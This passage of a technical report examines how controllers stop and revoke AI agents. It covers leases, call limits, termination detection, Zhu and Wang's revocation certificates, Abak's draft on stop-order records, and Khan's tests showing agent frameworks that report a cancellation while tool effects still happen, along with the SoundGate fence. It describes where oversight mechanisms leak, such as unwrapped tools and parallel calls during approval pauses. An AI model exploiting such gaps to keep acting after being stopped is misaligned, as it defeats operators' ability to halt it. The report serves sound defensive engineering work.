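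Parakhin compared four methods in simulations, where time passes in steps called ticks. In one scenario, a single agent made exactly 100 calls per tick. In another, ten banking agents each acted in about half of the ticks, with a call limit of 60 and a lease of 120 ticks.

| Method | Unauthorised calls, fast agent | Unauthorised calls, banking agents |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast a stop order | 500 | 14.9 |
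| Agents check their permission at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 |
| Lease | 6,000 | 29.9 |
| Limit on calls | 50 | 32.3 |

The results for the fast agent match the formulas exactly, but this only confirms the arithmetic, because the two must agree when the agent never changes speed. The controller also withdrew permission at the very start, which is the worst possible timing for the lease.

In the banking scenario, the limit on calls did no better than the lease, and its longest outdated permission lasted 37 ticks on average, compared with 20 under the lease. The timing favoured the lease, because the withdrawal came at tick 100 of 120. But limiting calls does have a weakness with slow agents, since an agent that makes one call a day could use a 50-call permission for seven weeks after the controller decided to stop it.

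The limit also applies separately to each type of permission, so an agent with ten permissions for 50 calls each can make 500 calls. As Parakhin acknowledges, the limit counts calls regardless of the harm they do, so a compromised agent could use its last few calls for the most damaging actions available.

A smaller n requires more renewals. With n = 50, the agent needs one renewal for every 50 calls, or 2% of its calls, and with n = 10 this rises to 10%. On a slow network, each renewal can also delay the work. If a request and its answer take 40 seconds and B doesn't ask until it has used all its calls, B makes 50 calls in 25 seconds and then waits 40 seconds for the renewal.

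A controller can use both limits and end the permission after 30 seconds or 50 calls, whichever comes first. An agent that makes calls quickly then loses the permission before the 30 seconds are up, and a slow agent still loses it at 30 seconds.

### Lost renewals and controller outages

The main objection to leases is that they also stop agents that nobody wanted to stop. B stops if the network loses B's renewals, and every agent stops if the controller goes down.

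How easily an outage stops B depends on the lease length L and the time R between renewal requests. Suppose L is 30 seconds, R is 10 seconds, and B sent its last successful request at noon. B asks again at 12:00:10 and 12:00:20, but a request at 12:00:30 would be too late because the lease ends then. An outage that starts at 12:00:10 and lasts just over 10 seconds blocks both requests and stops B. In general, B is sure to keep running through an outage of up to about L − 2R seconds, less the time a request and its answer take to travel.

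| Lease length L | Time between requests R | Outage B is sure to survive | Longest B can work after the last grant | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 10 s | about 10 s | 30 s | 60 |
| 30 s | 5 s | about 20 s | 30 s | 60 |
| 60 s | 5 s | about 50 s | 60 s | 120 |
| 300 s | 30 s | about 240 s | 300 s | 600 |

More frequent requests help and add little overhead, but the benefit is limited because B can't distinguish a controller that has withdrawn its permission from one that is cut off. Whatever the values of L and R, if B can work through every 50-second outage, it can also work for 50 seconds after the controller decides to stop it.

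Message delay can also stop a healthy agent. In the example system, a slow request and a slow answer together take 40 seconds, so every 30-second grant would expire before it arrived. B would stop on time, but it could do no work until the network recovered. With a 60-second lease, each grant would arrive with 20 seconds left, and B could keep working if it sent a request every 5 seconds without waiting for earlier answers. A lease can stop an agent without a bound on message delay, but guaranteeing that a healthy agent keeps running requires one.

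Deochake simulated 100 healthy agents that sent heartbeats every 10 seconds, with a 30-second limit on heartbeat age. When the network lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. With a 10-second limit, they refused 1.11%. Under the 30-second limit, a service refuses an agent that already has a heartbeat only after four losses in a row, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so most of the refusals under that limit probably came from new agents whose first heartbeat was lost.

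The simulation assumed that messages are lost independently, but real losses come in bursts. Cristian and Fetzer sent 3 million messages over a busy local network and lost about 2.9% of them, including 53 in a row between the same two programs. The longest burst in the test between Switzerland and Japan would stop an agent holding any lease in the table except the last.

Deochake suggests three remedies:

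- The parent can send heartbeats by two routes. This works as calculated only if the routes don't fail together.
- The services can accept older heartbeats, which lengthens the bound by the same amount.
- The parent can sign heartbeats for future periods in advance. In the simulation, a reserve of three cut wrongful refusals at 10% loss from 0.15% to 0.01%. But a stopped agent can use the reserve too, so the 40-second bound becomes 70 seconds unless somebody can reach the services and cancel the parent's key.

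When the controller fails, all its agents stop at about the same time. Deochake writes that a healthy group freezes after 40 seconds without heartbeats, and calls this unacceptable for critical work. Leases lapsed during a cloud outage in one of the incidents described later in this report.

Backup controllers help, but if any one of three can renew B's lease, a single controller that has missed the decision to stop B can keep it running indefinitely. Requiring renewals from two of the three means B can keep running if one controller crashes, and any two can stop it by refusing to renew.

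Short leases make recovery easier. After a crash, a restarted file server in Gray and Cheriton's design accepts no changes until the longest lease term it granted has passed, so it needs to store only that term, not a record of every lease. An agent controller can likewise wait out the longest lease before it reassigns work.

Gray and Cheriton found that a 10-second lease produced only 4.5% more server traffic than one that never expired, and they recommended leases of about that length. However, a workstation whose lease has expired just contacts the server again before its next read, whereas an agent may be in the middle of something it can't safely leave unfinished when its lease expires.

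### When an abrupt stop does harm

A document search can stop anywhere without harm, but stopping some tasks partway leaves things worse than letting B finish. B's lease might expire after it has switched off a firewall to install an update but before it can switch the firewall back on, or after it has withdrawn money from one account but before it has paid the money into another. Stopping at once does harm in these cases whether the stop was deliberate or the result of a lost renewal.

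The effect of an expired lease also depends on how the system enforces it. If the gateway refuses B's calls, B can continue from the same point when a new grant arrives, but if a watchdog restarts the machine, B loses any unsaved work.

An operator can compare the two kinds of error by roughly estimating how often each would happen. Suppose outages of more than 20 seconds happen once a week, outages of more than 50 seconds happen twice a year, and the controller has reason to stop B five times a year. With requests every 5 seconds, lengthening the lease from 30 to 60 seconds prevents up to 50 unwanted stops a year, but it also allows up to 60 more calls each time the controller has reason to stop B, or 300 a year. For document searches, the longer lease is clearly better. For payments, 300 more wrong payments could cost far more than 50 interruptions, so the operator might give searches a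 60-second lease and payments a 30-second one.

For work that mustn't stop halfway, the controller can add a closing permission to each grant. When the main lease ends, B can't start anything new, but for another minute it can make a few named calls, such as switching the firewall back on or depositing money it has already withdrawn. The controller has to include this permission in advance, because a later message might not get through. With the extra minute, B's authority ends about 90 seconds after the last grant. If B may be at fault, the gateway can make the closing calls instead.

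## Establishing that all work has stopped

After a controller has stopped handing out work and given the agents time to finish safely, it still has to find out when nothing more will happen. Suppose it asks every agent in the example system whether it is idle. Sub-agent D finished its last job at noon, sent the result to worker B and went idle. B was already idle because it was waiting for D. Every agent truthfully reports that it is idle. But D's result is one of the slow messages, and when it reaches B at 12:00:20, B starts deleting files again.

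Asking the agents again a minute later does not establish that all work has stopped, because without a bound on message delay, a result could still be in transit. The controller needs a method that accounts for messages as well as agents.

### A signal for every message

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, solved this problem for work that starts in one place and spreads as machines pass parts of it to others. They count the work as finished when no machine will send or receive anything more and the whole network is "as dead as a doornail". Their method adds signals, which travel in the opposite direction to the messages. Each agent follows three rules:

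1. It answers every message with exactly one signal. It keeps count of the signals it owes to others and the signals it is waiting for.
2. If it owes nothing and is waiting for nothing when a message arrives, it records the sender as its parent.
3. It may answer other messages at any time, but it answers the one from its parent last, once it has finished its work and is waiting for no signals.

The controller concludes that all work has finished when it is waiting for no signals itself.

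In the example, suppose A and C have already finished and answered the orchestrator. The table lists the remaining messages, starting when D sends its result. In each pair of numbers, the first is how many signals an agent still has to send, and the second is how many it is waiting to receive.

| Event | Controller waiting for | Orchestrator | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D sends its result and goes idle | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
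| The result reaches B | 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B's signal for the result reaches D | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| D's signal for its job reaches B | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B finishes, and its signal reaches the orchestrator | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The orchestrator's signal reaches the controller | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the top row, B and D are both idle, the state that misled the controller earlier. This time D can't answer B because D is still waiting for a signal about its result. B therefore can't answer the orchestrator, so the controller keeps waiting.

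The same reasoning works for any group. An agent with unfinished business always has a parent waiting for its signal. That parent has unfinished business too, so it also has a parent, and the chain leads back to the controller. The chain can't form a loop, because an agent chooses a parent only when it has no unfinished business, and such an agent can't be another agent's parent. A message in transit counts as unfinished business for its sender.

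Dijkstra and Scholten prove a safety theorem and a liveness theorem. The safety theorem is that when the controller is not waiting for any signals, all the work has finished. The liveness theorem is that after the work finishes, the controller reaches this state within a bounded number of steps, though those steps can take any length of time. In the example, four signals remain after the result reaches B. If B has no more work to do, these signals take 0.2 seconds at the usual speed and 80 seconds if every message is slow.

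The liveness theorem assumes that each agent sends only finitely many messages and never delays a permitted signal forever. The signals also have to arrive. If D crashes or the network permanently loses one signal, the controller waits forever, but it never wrongly concludes that the work has finished.

### Counting messages and taking snapshots

Mattern (1987), in *Algorithms for distributed termination detection*, gives several methods that count messages instead. Each agent counts the messages it has sent and received, and the controller compares the totals. These methods work even if messages arrive out of order, as long as each one eventually arrives.

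Comparing them once is not enough, because the agents report at different moments. Suppose all counts start at zero:

1. B reports that it is idle and has sent and received nothing.
2. A sends B a request, goes idle and reports one message sent.
3. B receives the request, starts work and sends a request to D.
4. D receives its request, finishes the job and reports one message received.

The totals are one message sent and one received, and every agent was idle when it reported, but B is still working. The totals leave out B's receipt of one message and its sending of another, so they match.

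The remedy is to collect the counts twice, again taking each agent's report only when it is idle. If the total received in the first round equals the total sent in the second, all work had stopped by the end of the first round. This is because, between the rounds, the true number of messages received is at least the first round's total, and the true number sent is at most the second round's total. Messages can't be received before they are sent, so if the two totals are equal, the true numbers must be equal too. Therefore no message was in transit at that moment, and no agent had received a message since its first report that could have restarted its work.

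In the example, the controller found in the first round that one message had been received. In the second round it finds that two have been sent, so it has to continue. If no more messages are sent, it again finds two sent in the third round, which matches the number it found had been received in the second.

A snapshot records the state of a whole system while it runs, including the messages in transit. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, give a method for taking one, and Kshemkalyani and Singhal (2008), in *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms*, set out its rules. The agent that starts the snapshot records its own state and sends a special message, called a marker, on each of its outgoing links. Every other agent does the same when it first receives a marker. After recording its state, an agent also records any message that arrives on a link before that link's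 marker. The snapshot is complete when every agent has received a marker on every incoming link.

The method requires each link to deliver messages in the order they were sent. If D sent its result before its marker, B receives the result before the marker. If B has not yet recorded its state when the result arrives, the snapshot includes the result as received. Otherwise, the snapshot includes it as a message in transit.

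The snapshot is out of date by the time the controller has assembled it. This doesn't matter for detecting termination, which Chandy and Lamport call a stable property because it remains true once it becomes true.

None of these methods uses a timeout or a delay bound. They all need every message to arrive eventually, because one permanently lost message can leave a signal unanswered, two totals unequal or a snapshot incomplete.

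### What can still act when every agent is idle

Termination is stable in these models because only a message can wake an idle machine. AI agents can leave behind several things that act without such a message:

- **Queued jobs.** B may have put 200 deletions into a queue that another service works through.
- **Scheduled triggers.** D may have set a clean-up script to run at 3 a.m.
- **Delegated credentials.** B may have given a token to an agent at another company, which can keep using it.
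- **Accepted operations.** A payment provider may have accepted a payment that it will carry out overnight.

At 2:59 a.m., every agent could be idle with no message in transit, and D's script would still run a minute later.

A designer could treat the queue as another participant and require a signal from it for each job. The controller would then detect correctly when the queue was empty, but only after the service had made all 200 deletions. Termination detection waits for work to finish, whereas the purpose of stopping B is to prevent the work. A nightly script would also keep the controller waiting forever, because the script never stops producing messages.

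Waiting for everything to go idle can also be too strict. Worker C might do jobs for a second team, which the controller has no reason to stop. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a preprint, gives a rule for which agents should lose authority when somebody withdraws one delegation. If a single valid chain of delegations is enough to authorize an agent, the agent loses authority only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn delegation. Liu and colleagues replayed 500 recorded runs of workflows built with the agent framework LangGraph, and the rule preserved authority in all 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid parent. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation would have stopped those agents.

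The effects of two withdrawals have to be worked out together. If the orchestrators of both teams withdraw their delegations to C, C is left without authority, though either withdrawal alone would not have this effect. VERA determines which agents should stop but does not specify how they are notified.

### Retiring one approval

Zhu and Wang's preprint *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (September 2026) combines these problems. It defines root-scoped authorization quiescence, where a root is the original grant from which other permissions derive, such as an operator's approval of a job. The system reaches this state when no remaining agent, job, credential or message can cause a new effect under that grant. Work under other grants may continue.

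Suppose the orchestrator, B and D all work under approval 7. Retiring it takes five steps:

1. **Make the cut.** The controller's ledger records, in one indivisible step, that approval 7 has ended. The same record fixes the list of services that must report, and the list of messages that agents have already sent under the approval. Nobody can issue or extend a permission under approval 7 after this.
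2. **Install the fences.** Each service that can cause an effect learns of the cut and starts refusing requests under approval 7.
3. **Account for what remains.** Each service lists the tasks, queued jobs, triggers, credentials and accepted operations that depended on the approval. It has to show that each one has ended, can cause no further effect, or now runs under another approval.
4. **Match the messages.** Every message on the frozen list must have exactly one outcome. A listed task accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under a deadline that the system enforces.
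5. **Check the evidence.** A separate verifier examines the signed reports and issues a certificate if they are complete and consistent.

As with any order to refuse B's calls, B can keep making payments until news of the cut reaches the payment provider. If that takes 20 seconds, the provider can accept 40 payments during the delay. It must then issue a signed receipt for each one, showing that it accepted the payment before installing the fence. It determines this from the order of events in its own log, so nobody has to compare clocks on different machines.

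If the news took a day to arrive, the provider could accept 172,800 payments, and the controller could still get a valid certificate. The certificate guarantees that the system has accounted for the earlier effects and that no new ones can follow. It does not limit how many effects happen before the fences are in place, but a lease held at the gateway can.

Step 4 deals with the message between B and D. Zhu and Wang prove that even if every service reports that it has no work left, this doesn't establish that all work has stopped, because a message may still be travelling between two of them. They match individual message numbers instead of comparing totals, so two omissions can't cancel out as they did in the counting example.

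Suppose C's current task relies on approval 7, but approval 8 would also be sufficient. C can continue after approval 7 ends if the system switches the task to approval 8 in one indivisible step, without changing what the task may do. Relabelling the task isn't enough. If the task needs both approvals, it can't continue once approval 7 ends.

### Three verdicts

The verifier gives one of three verdicts:

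| Verdict | When the verifier gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every service has reported, every fence is in place, and every task and message has an acceptable outcome | All services account for everything under approval 7 |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows something unfinished or a breach of a fence | One of B's deletions is still in a queue |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and nothing proves that work remains | The payment provider hasn't replied |

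If a deletion is still queued and the payment provider hasn't responded, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the provider's response couldn't change it. A timeout never changes any other verdict to "quiescent". An operator may decide to proceed after an hour without a response, but must do so without a certificate.

Agents can also be quiescent without having finished their job, and the certificate does not undo payments that the provider accepted before its fence.

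### Safety and convergence

Zhu and Wang's safety theorem is that once the verifier issues a certificate, the retired approval can't lead to any new effect within the listed services. The certificate requires each provider's fence to be in place already, and fences stay in place through crashes and restarts. If a provider later receives a payment request under approval 7, for example, its fence will refuse the payment.

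None of the theorem's nine assumptions limits how late a message can be, but they are demanding in other ways. The list of services must be complete, every effect must pass through a working fence, and every task must carry an accurate record of the approvals it depends on. The ledger must also hold a complete list of the messages sent between services at the moment of the cut, which requires services to record each handover in the ledger before sending the message. If B has to register every job with the ledger before passing it to D, slow messages could add 40 seconds to each handover.

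A separate convergence theorem states that the verifier eventually issues the certificate. This needs the nine safety assumptions and several more about delivery and fairness:

- Every required service eventually installs its fence and returns complete, stable evidence.
- Temporary gaps and disagreements in the evidence eventually clear up.
- Only finitely many tasks, effects and messages depend on the retired approval.
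- Every message eventually arrives, meets a fence that refuses it, or expires under an enforced deadline.
- Whenever the system is able to install a fence, close a task or switch it to another approval, it eventually does so.
- Every remaining task eventually reaches one of the acceptable outcomes.
- No service signs two contradictory versions of the same report. If one does, the verdict for that shutdown can never become "quiescent", and the controller has to start again.

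All of these guarantee only that something happens eventually, so the theorem does not bound how long the certificate will take. If one provider stays unreachable forever, the certificate is never issued.

Zhu and Wang make a similar distinction in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, a companion preprint about agents that replace or copy themselves. If a copy is offline when the controller withdraws its parent agent's authority, the checkpoint blocks any effect the copy attempts when it returns. This safety guarantee needs no delivery deadline, but starting an authorised successor requires eventual delivery.

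### Services that nobody can inspect or fence

Suppose B can use an outside email service that offers no way to list or block scheduled messages. Zhu and Wang compare a case where the service has nothing left to send for B with one where it holds a message that it will send at nine the next morning. The verifier cannot observe any difference between the two.

A verifier that returns "quiescent" is wrong in the second situation, but one that never does withholds a correct certificate in the first. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the verifier would return each answer with the same probability in both situations. The only safe verdict is "indeterminate". Leaving the service off the list would only hide the problem, so one such service blocks the certificate for the whole group.

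This is an indistinguishability argument, like the one about telling a slow agent from a crashed one, but a bound on message delay would not help here. The email service could answer every request within 50 milliseconds and still hold B's message until morning, because the delay occurs inside the service.

The service can solve the problem by offering a reliable list of pending messages, a way to block them, or an enforced expiry. For example, if it discards anything unsent after 24 hours, the controller can make sure that B can submit nothing more and then wait 24 hours. If the service offers none of these, the operator can bar agents from using it, or route their email through a gateway that holds each message until its sending time. The gateway could then list and cancel pending messages.

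### The authors' own tests

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the system and ran 17 scenarios. Every outcome matched the one they had specified beforehand.

The most informative scenarios compare three ways of stopping the same late effect. In each, a worker process had already scheduled the effect when the controller sent a cancellation. The worker acknowledged the cancellation, then attempted the effect.

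| Action taken | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, cut and fence | 2 | Refused in both |

The timing was the same throughout, so the fence caused the difference. The fence also worked when the ledger restarted, and when a second process that had opened the ledger before the cut tried to act on its outdated copy. In other scenarios that tested the verdicts, the verifier returned "indeterminate" for the two with missing evidence and "not quiescent" for the two with an open task or a message in transit.

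Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate program to check the recorded runs. Its results matched all 17 outcomes, and it rejected all 44 altered recordings, including one in which they had moved the sending of a message to after the cut. They recalculated the digital fingerprints after each alteration, so the checker had to detect that the events made no sense rather than just that the file had been changed.

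These results show that the program follows its own rules in the cases its designers thought of. The designers also wrote the scenarios, the expected outcomes and the checker, and nobody else has reported repeating the tests. The tests ran locally, with harmless records in place of payments and deletions. No real provider took part, so the tests don't show whether providers would supply the fences, lists and receipts that the proofs assume, or how long it would take to obtain a certificate over a real network.

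### Recording whether a stop order arrived

Many operators won't have a certificate of this kind and will have to rely on records of which orders they sent and which replies came back. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) proposes rules for interpreting these records. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted by an independent researcher to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is dated September 2026, expires in March 2027, and has not been adopted as a standard. The only implementations it lists are Abak's own partial ones.

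The draft separates four facts that a word like "stopped" can conflate: the controller sent the order, the agent received it, the agent applied it, and somebody observed the result. Evidence that one of these happened does not establish that the next one did.

It also treats an order to several agents as several delivery obligations, one for each target. A stop order to the five agents in the example system creates five obligations, whose records might look like this:

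| Target | Delivery | Agent's response | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Confirmed | Applied | No calls in the next 5 minutes |
| A | Confirmed | Applied | Unknown |
| B | Confirmed | Refused | Still making calls |
| C | Failed: the network rejected the message | Unknown | Unknown |
| D | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown |

A's confirmation doesn't show whether D received the order, even though the controller sent both the same one. The controller may report the order as fully delivered only when all five deliveries are confirmed. It must also set the list of targets before reading the replies. If it built the list from the replies, D would be missing from the record and delivery would look more complete than it was.

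Suppose D has 30 seconds to acknowledge the order, and the controller has no matching acknowledgement when the time runs out. The order may still be on its way, or D may have received it and the acknowledgement may be late. D's logging may also have failed, or a wrong identifier may have kept the controller from matching the reply. The lack of a match doesn't show whether D received the order, so the draft calls the delivery "unconfirmed".

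If an acknowledgement arrives after 45 seconds, the controller can mark the delivery as confirmed in a new report. The draft recommends keeping the earlier report with its cut-off time, because it correctly recorded the information the controller had then. A deadline can still trigger a response, such as resending the order, alerting a person or having the gateway refuse D's calls. The draft leaves this choice to the operator but doesn't allow the controller to treat an unconfirmed order as delivered.

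Calls already under way need separate records. Suppose B's payment reached the provider just before the gateway applied a stop order. A successful stop order doesn't show that the provider cancelled the payment, so the payment's outcome stays unknown until the provider supplies evidence. If another payment has passed the gateway's initial check but the gateway hasn't yet sent it to the provider, the gateway can still block it. The record should then show both the approval and the later refusal.

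Even if every agent on the list confirms that it has stopped, the list may omit a sub-agent that started too late to be included. The draft therefore includes the question of whether somebody has verified that the list is complete or only declared it complete.

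## Experiments on cancellation, timeouts and revocation in agent software

A record that an agent has stopped is only as reliable as the software report it is based on. Two sets of experiments from 2026 found software reporting a stop while the agent's actions could still take effect. Khan's *Stop Means Stop*, in its August revision, tests agent frameworks, the libraries that run an agent's loop and let developers cancel a run or set a deadline. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tracks the withdrawal of a permission across several machines to the gateways that should enforce it. Both papers are preprints, and nobody else has reported repeating their main tests.

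### Six frameworks and a scripted agent

Khan tested LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The basic tests replaced the AI model with a script that always requested the same tool calls. Each tool added an entry to a log instead of performing a real action, so Khan could check whether the entry appeared before or after the framework reported that the run had stopped.

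He fixed beforehand what would count as a violation:

- The caller sees that the run is cancelled, and an effect happens afterwards.
- The caller receives a timeout, and an effect happens afterwards.
- A run pauses for a person's approval, and a parallel branch of the same run causes an effect before the person decides.
- A paused run resumes and repeats an effect that had already happened.

He also committed to writing a narrower paper, a case study of two frameworks, if the others passed every test and the maintainers fixed the faults before he submitted it, but that didn't happen. Each verdict was the same in at least three separate environments, so chance timing is unlikely to explain the results.

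### Why an effect follows a cancellation

Suppose B's payment tool spends 5 seconds checking an account before it sends a payment, and the controller cancels the run 2 seconds into the check. Whether the payment still goes out depends on the tool's code.

The Python frameworks use asyncio, a library that runs many tasks in one thread by switching to another task whenever the current one has to wait. An asynchronous tool, meaning one written for this library, hands back control each time it waits, and a cancellation can interrupt it at that point. B's tool would stop during the account check and never send the payment.

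Many tools are blocking functions, which would hold up every other task until they finished, so a framework can run them on a separate worker thread while the main task waits for the result. Cancelling the run ends the wait, but the thread keeps running because Python has no safe way to stop a thread from outside. For example, a thread could send a payment at second 5 even though the caller saw the cancellation at second 2.

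All five Python frameworks failed to prevent the effect in this case. Khan also tried an asynchronous tool on three of them, and each stopped it cleanly. LangGraph.js failed even with asynchronous code. JavaScript represents an operation in progress as a promise, which other code can't interrupt, so the framework acknowledged the cancellation while the operation continued.

| Framework | Cancelled during a blocking tool | Cancelled during an asynchronous tool | Deadline passed during a tool call |
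|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late effect | Clean | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | No result | Clean |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | Clean | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | Clean | Clean for asynchronous tools; refuses to set a timeout on blocking ones |
| CrewAI | Late effect | No result | Effect happens, then the timeout report comes |
| LangGraph.js | Not applicable | Late effect | Late effect |

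A controller can't tell from the word "cancelled" which of these cases applies. Two tools with the same name and purpose can behave differently because one is written as a blocking function and the other as an asynchronous one.

### What a timeout report means

A deadline is a cancellation triggered by a clock, so threads and promises cause the same problems for it. The frameworks differed more on deadlines, partly because they offer different controls. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from outside, as a developer would have to.

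The OpenAI Agents SDK is unusual in rejecting timeouts that it can't enforce. If a developer tries to attach a timeout to a blocking tool, the SDK raises an error before the agent starts.

CrewAI passes the test as Khan defined it, because no effect follows the timeout report. But the report comes only after the work has finished. With a 10-second limit and a tool that runs for a minute, the caller would wait the full minute and learn of the timeout only after the effect had happened. Khan lists this as a separate fault.

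The danger grows when a caller assumes that a call that timed out had no effect. If B's payment has a 3-second deadline, the caller receives the timeout at second 3 and may ask another worker to pay. If the first payment then goes out at second 5, the customer has paid twice. Waiting before the retry is safe only if something limits how long the abandoned call can keep running. An ordinary thread has no such limit, so the difficulty of telling a slow machine from a crashed one also arises inside a single program.

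### Approvals and resumed runs

Five of the six frameworks let a developer require a person's approval before a tool runs, and all five failed Khan's test of this feature. When an agent's model issues two tool calls at once and one needs approval, the framework pauses that call but lets the other continue, so the other can take effect while the person is still reading the request. Khan left CrewAI out of this comparison because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

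In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 effects scheduled in the same step as the approval request happened while the workflow was paused for approval. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps or the 363 effects that came after the approval in the workflow happened during the pause.

Khan then connected real models to LangGraph, using three tasks likely to produce such parallel calls. An effect occurred during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. On τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude never combined a call that would need approval with a harmless lookup, in 71 chances. But GPT-4o requested two changes at once in 9 of its 52 relevant batches.

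Resuming a paused run repeated actions in LangGraph and LangGraph.js, because both restart the paused step from its beginning. A step that makes a payment before asking for approval therefore makes it twice. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK keep a record of finished work and didn't repeat it.

### Cancelling a task through its heartbeats

An obvious alternative is a durable execution engine, which records each finished step so that a job can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, a widely known engine of this type, with automatic retries switched off so that a retry couldn't be mistaken for a late effect.

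Temporal calls a unit of work, such as a tool call, an activity. Its documentation describes cancellation as cooperative, meaning that the activity's own code has to check for it. The only documented way for a cancellation to reach a running activity is through the heartbeats that the activity sends to show it is alive. The server can include a cancellation notice in its reply to a heartbeat.

Khan ran the same blocking activity with and without heartbeats. With heartbeats, the activity received the cancellation and caused no effect, but without them it completed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation.

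The heartbeat interval therefore adds to the time it takes to apply a stop order. Suppose an activity sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds over the slow network of the example system. After the cancellation reaches the server, it may take 10 seconds for the activity to send its next heartbeat, 20 seconds for that heartbeat to arrive and 20 seconds for the answer to come back. The activity can cause effects throughout those 50 seconds. Khan's test shows that the channel works, but its speed depends on these settings and on the network.

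Timeouts in Temporal behaved like those in LangGraph. An activity that ran past its deadline still completed its effect after the caller had received the timeout, and Temporal's log recorded the late completion. A parallel branch also caused its effect while another branch waited for approval. Khan doesn't count either behavior as a broken guarantee, since the documentation never suggests that Temporal prevents them. Temporal did prevent repeated effects, even after a forced replay of the job's whole history.

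### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, leaves the surviving thread alone and takes away its ability to cause an effect. SoundGate is a small separate program. The developer puts a wrapper around each tool, and before the tool changes anything outside, the wrapper sends SoundGate the identity of the run and a key that names the effect, such as "refund for order 81". SoundGate then goes through these checks in order:

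1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this effect, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the effect and the tool goes ahead.

In the payment example, the controller cancels the run at second 2, but the thread still finishes checking the account at second 5. SoundGate then rejects the thread's request to send the payment because the run has been cancelled. This is a fence like the one used for expired permissions, except that it uses the run's identity instead of a permission number.

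The key has to stay the same when a framework repeats a step. If the wrapper generates a new key each time, SoundGate treats the repeat as a new effect and lets it through.

SoundGate can't take back an effect after releasing it. If the thread pauses between the release and the payment, a cancellation during that pause comes too late to stop the payment. The same problem arises when a thread pauses after checking a lease.

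#### Results and cost

Khan repeated the failed tests on all six frameworks with SoundGate in place. SoundGate blocked every violation in all five repetitions on each framework. In the runs with live models, effects during an approval pause fell from 215 in 1,200 to none. Khan didn't have to change any framework's code, and the wrapper takes 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript.

He also checked whether SoundGate interfered with legitimate work. In 20 customer-service episodes from τ-bench, it released all 20 changes that the agent submitted with immediate approval. Submitting and approving a change took a median of 1.1 milliseconds, while the episodes lasted over half a minute.

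| How SoundGate runs | Median time for one decision |
|---|---|
| Decision alone, without communication | about 0.0003 ms |
| Separate program on the same machine | about 0.05 ms |
| Same, with each decision saved to disk first | about 7 to 11 ms |
| Three copies, with a simulated 10 ms network round trip | 21.5 ms |

Saving decisions to disk lets SoundGate keep its records of cancelled runs and released effects after a crash. In that mode it handled about 12,000 decisions a second from 128 concurrent clients. The version with three copies can also survive the loss of a machine. When Khan killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of an effect that the first had released. All of these delays are small compared with a model call that takes several seconds.

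When SoundGate fails, work stops, as it does when a lease is lost. If the wrapper can't reach SoundGate, it has to refuse the effect, and Khan confirmed this by killing the program partway through a session. An effect could also stay on hold forever if a person never answered the approval request, so he added a timer that rejects the effect when time runs out. In his test with a half-second limit, SoundGate refused an approval that came after the deadline.

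#### Every effect has to pass through

All of these results depend on every tool checking with SoundGate before it causes an effect. A single tool without a wrapper can still make a payment after the controller cancels its run. Khan considers finding all such tools in a real codebase to be the main difficulty in adopting the gate.

The operating system can enforce part of the condition. Khan placed the tools in an environment where they could reach only SoundGate's network address. A tool without a wrapper got an error when it tried to connect anywhere else, so its developer would notice the omission at the first attempt. Approved calls would also have to leave through SoundGate's machine. Network rules don't cover effects such as writing to a shared folder that another program watches, so Khan blocked those with separate Linux restrictions on system calls and file access.

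The machine-checked proofs apply to a model of SoundGate's rules. To check whether the actual program matches the model, Khan ran both through 12 million random operations and found no difference. The checking uncovered two faults in earlier versions. In one, a tool could resubmit an effect that was on hold, this time marked as needing no approval, and SoundGate would release it. A later approval of the original request would then release the effect a second time.

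### What is known about frequency and fixes

A scripted test that fails every time proves that the fault exists in that version of the software, but it doesn't show how often a real cancellation arrives while a blocking tool is running. That frequency depends on how long tools run and how often people cancel, and Khan measured neither in deployed systems.

Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers for reports from other people. He counted 13 that directly showed one of the faults: six about repeated effects, five about parallel approvals and two about cancellation. One of the cancellation reports describes a LlamaIndex handler that kept running after its run was cancelled or timed out, although Khan found no fault in his own timeout test on LlamaIndex. None of the five approval reports describes an effect that happened while somebody was deciding. Khan treats the count as a lower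 limit. Most of the reports concern LangGraph, which has the largest tracker.

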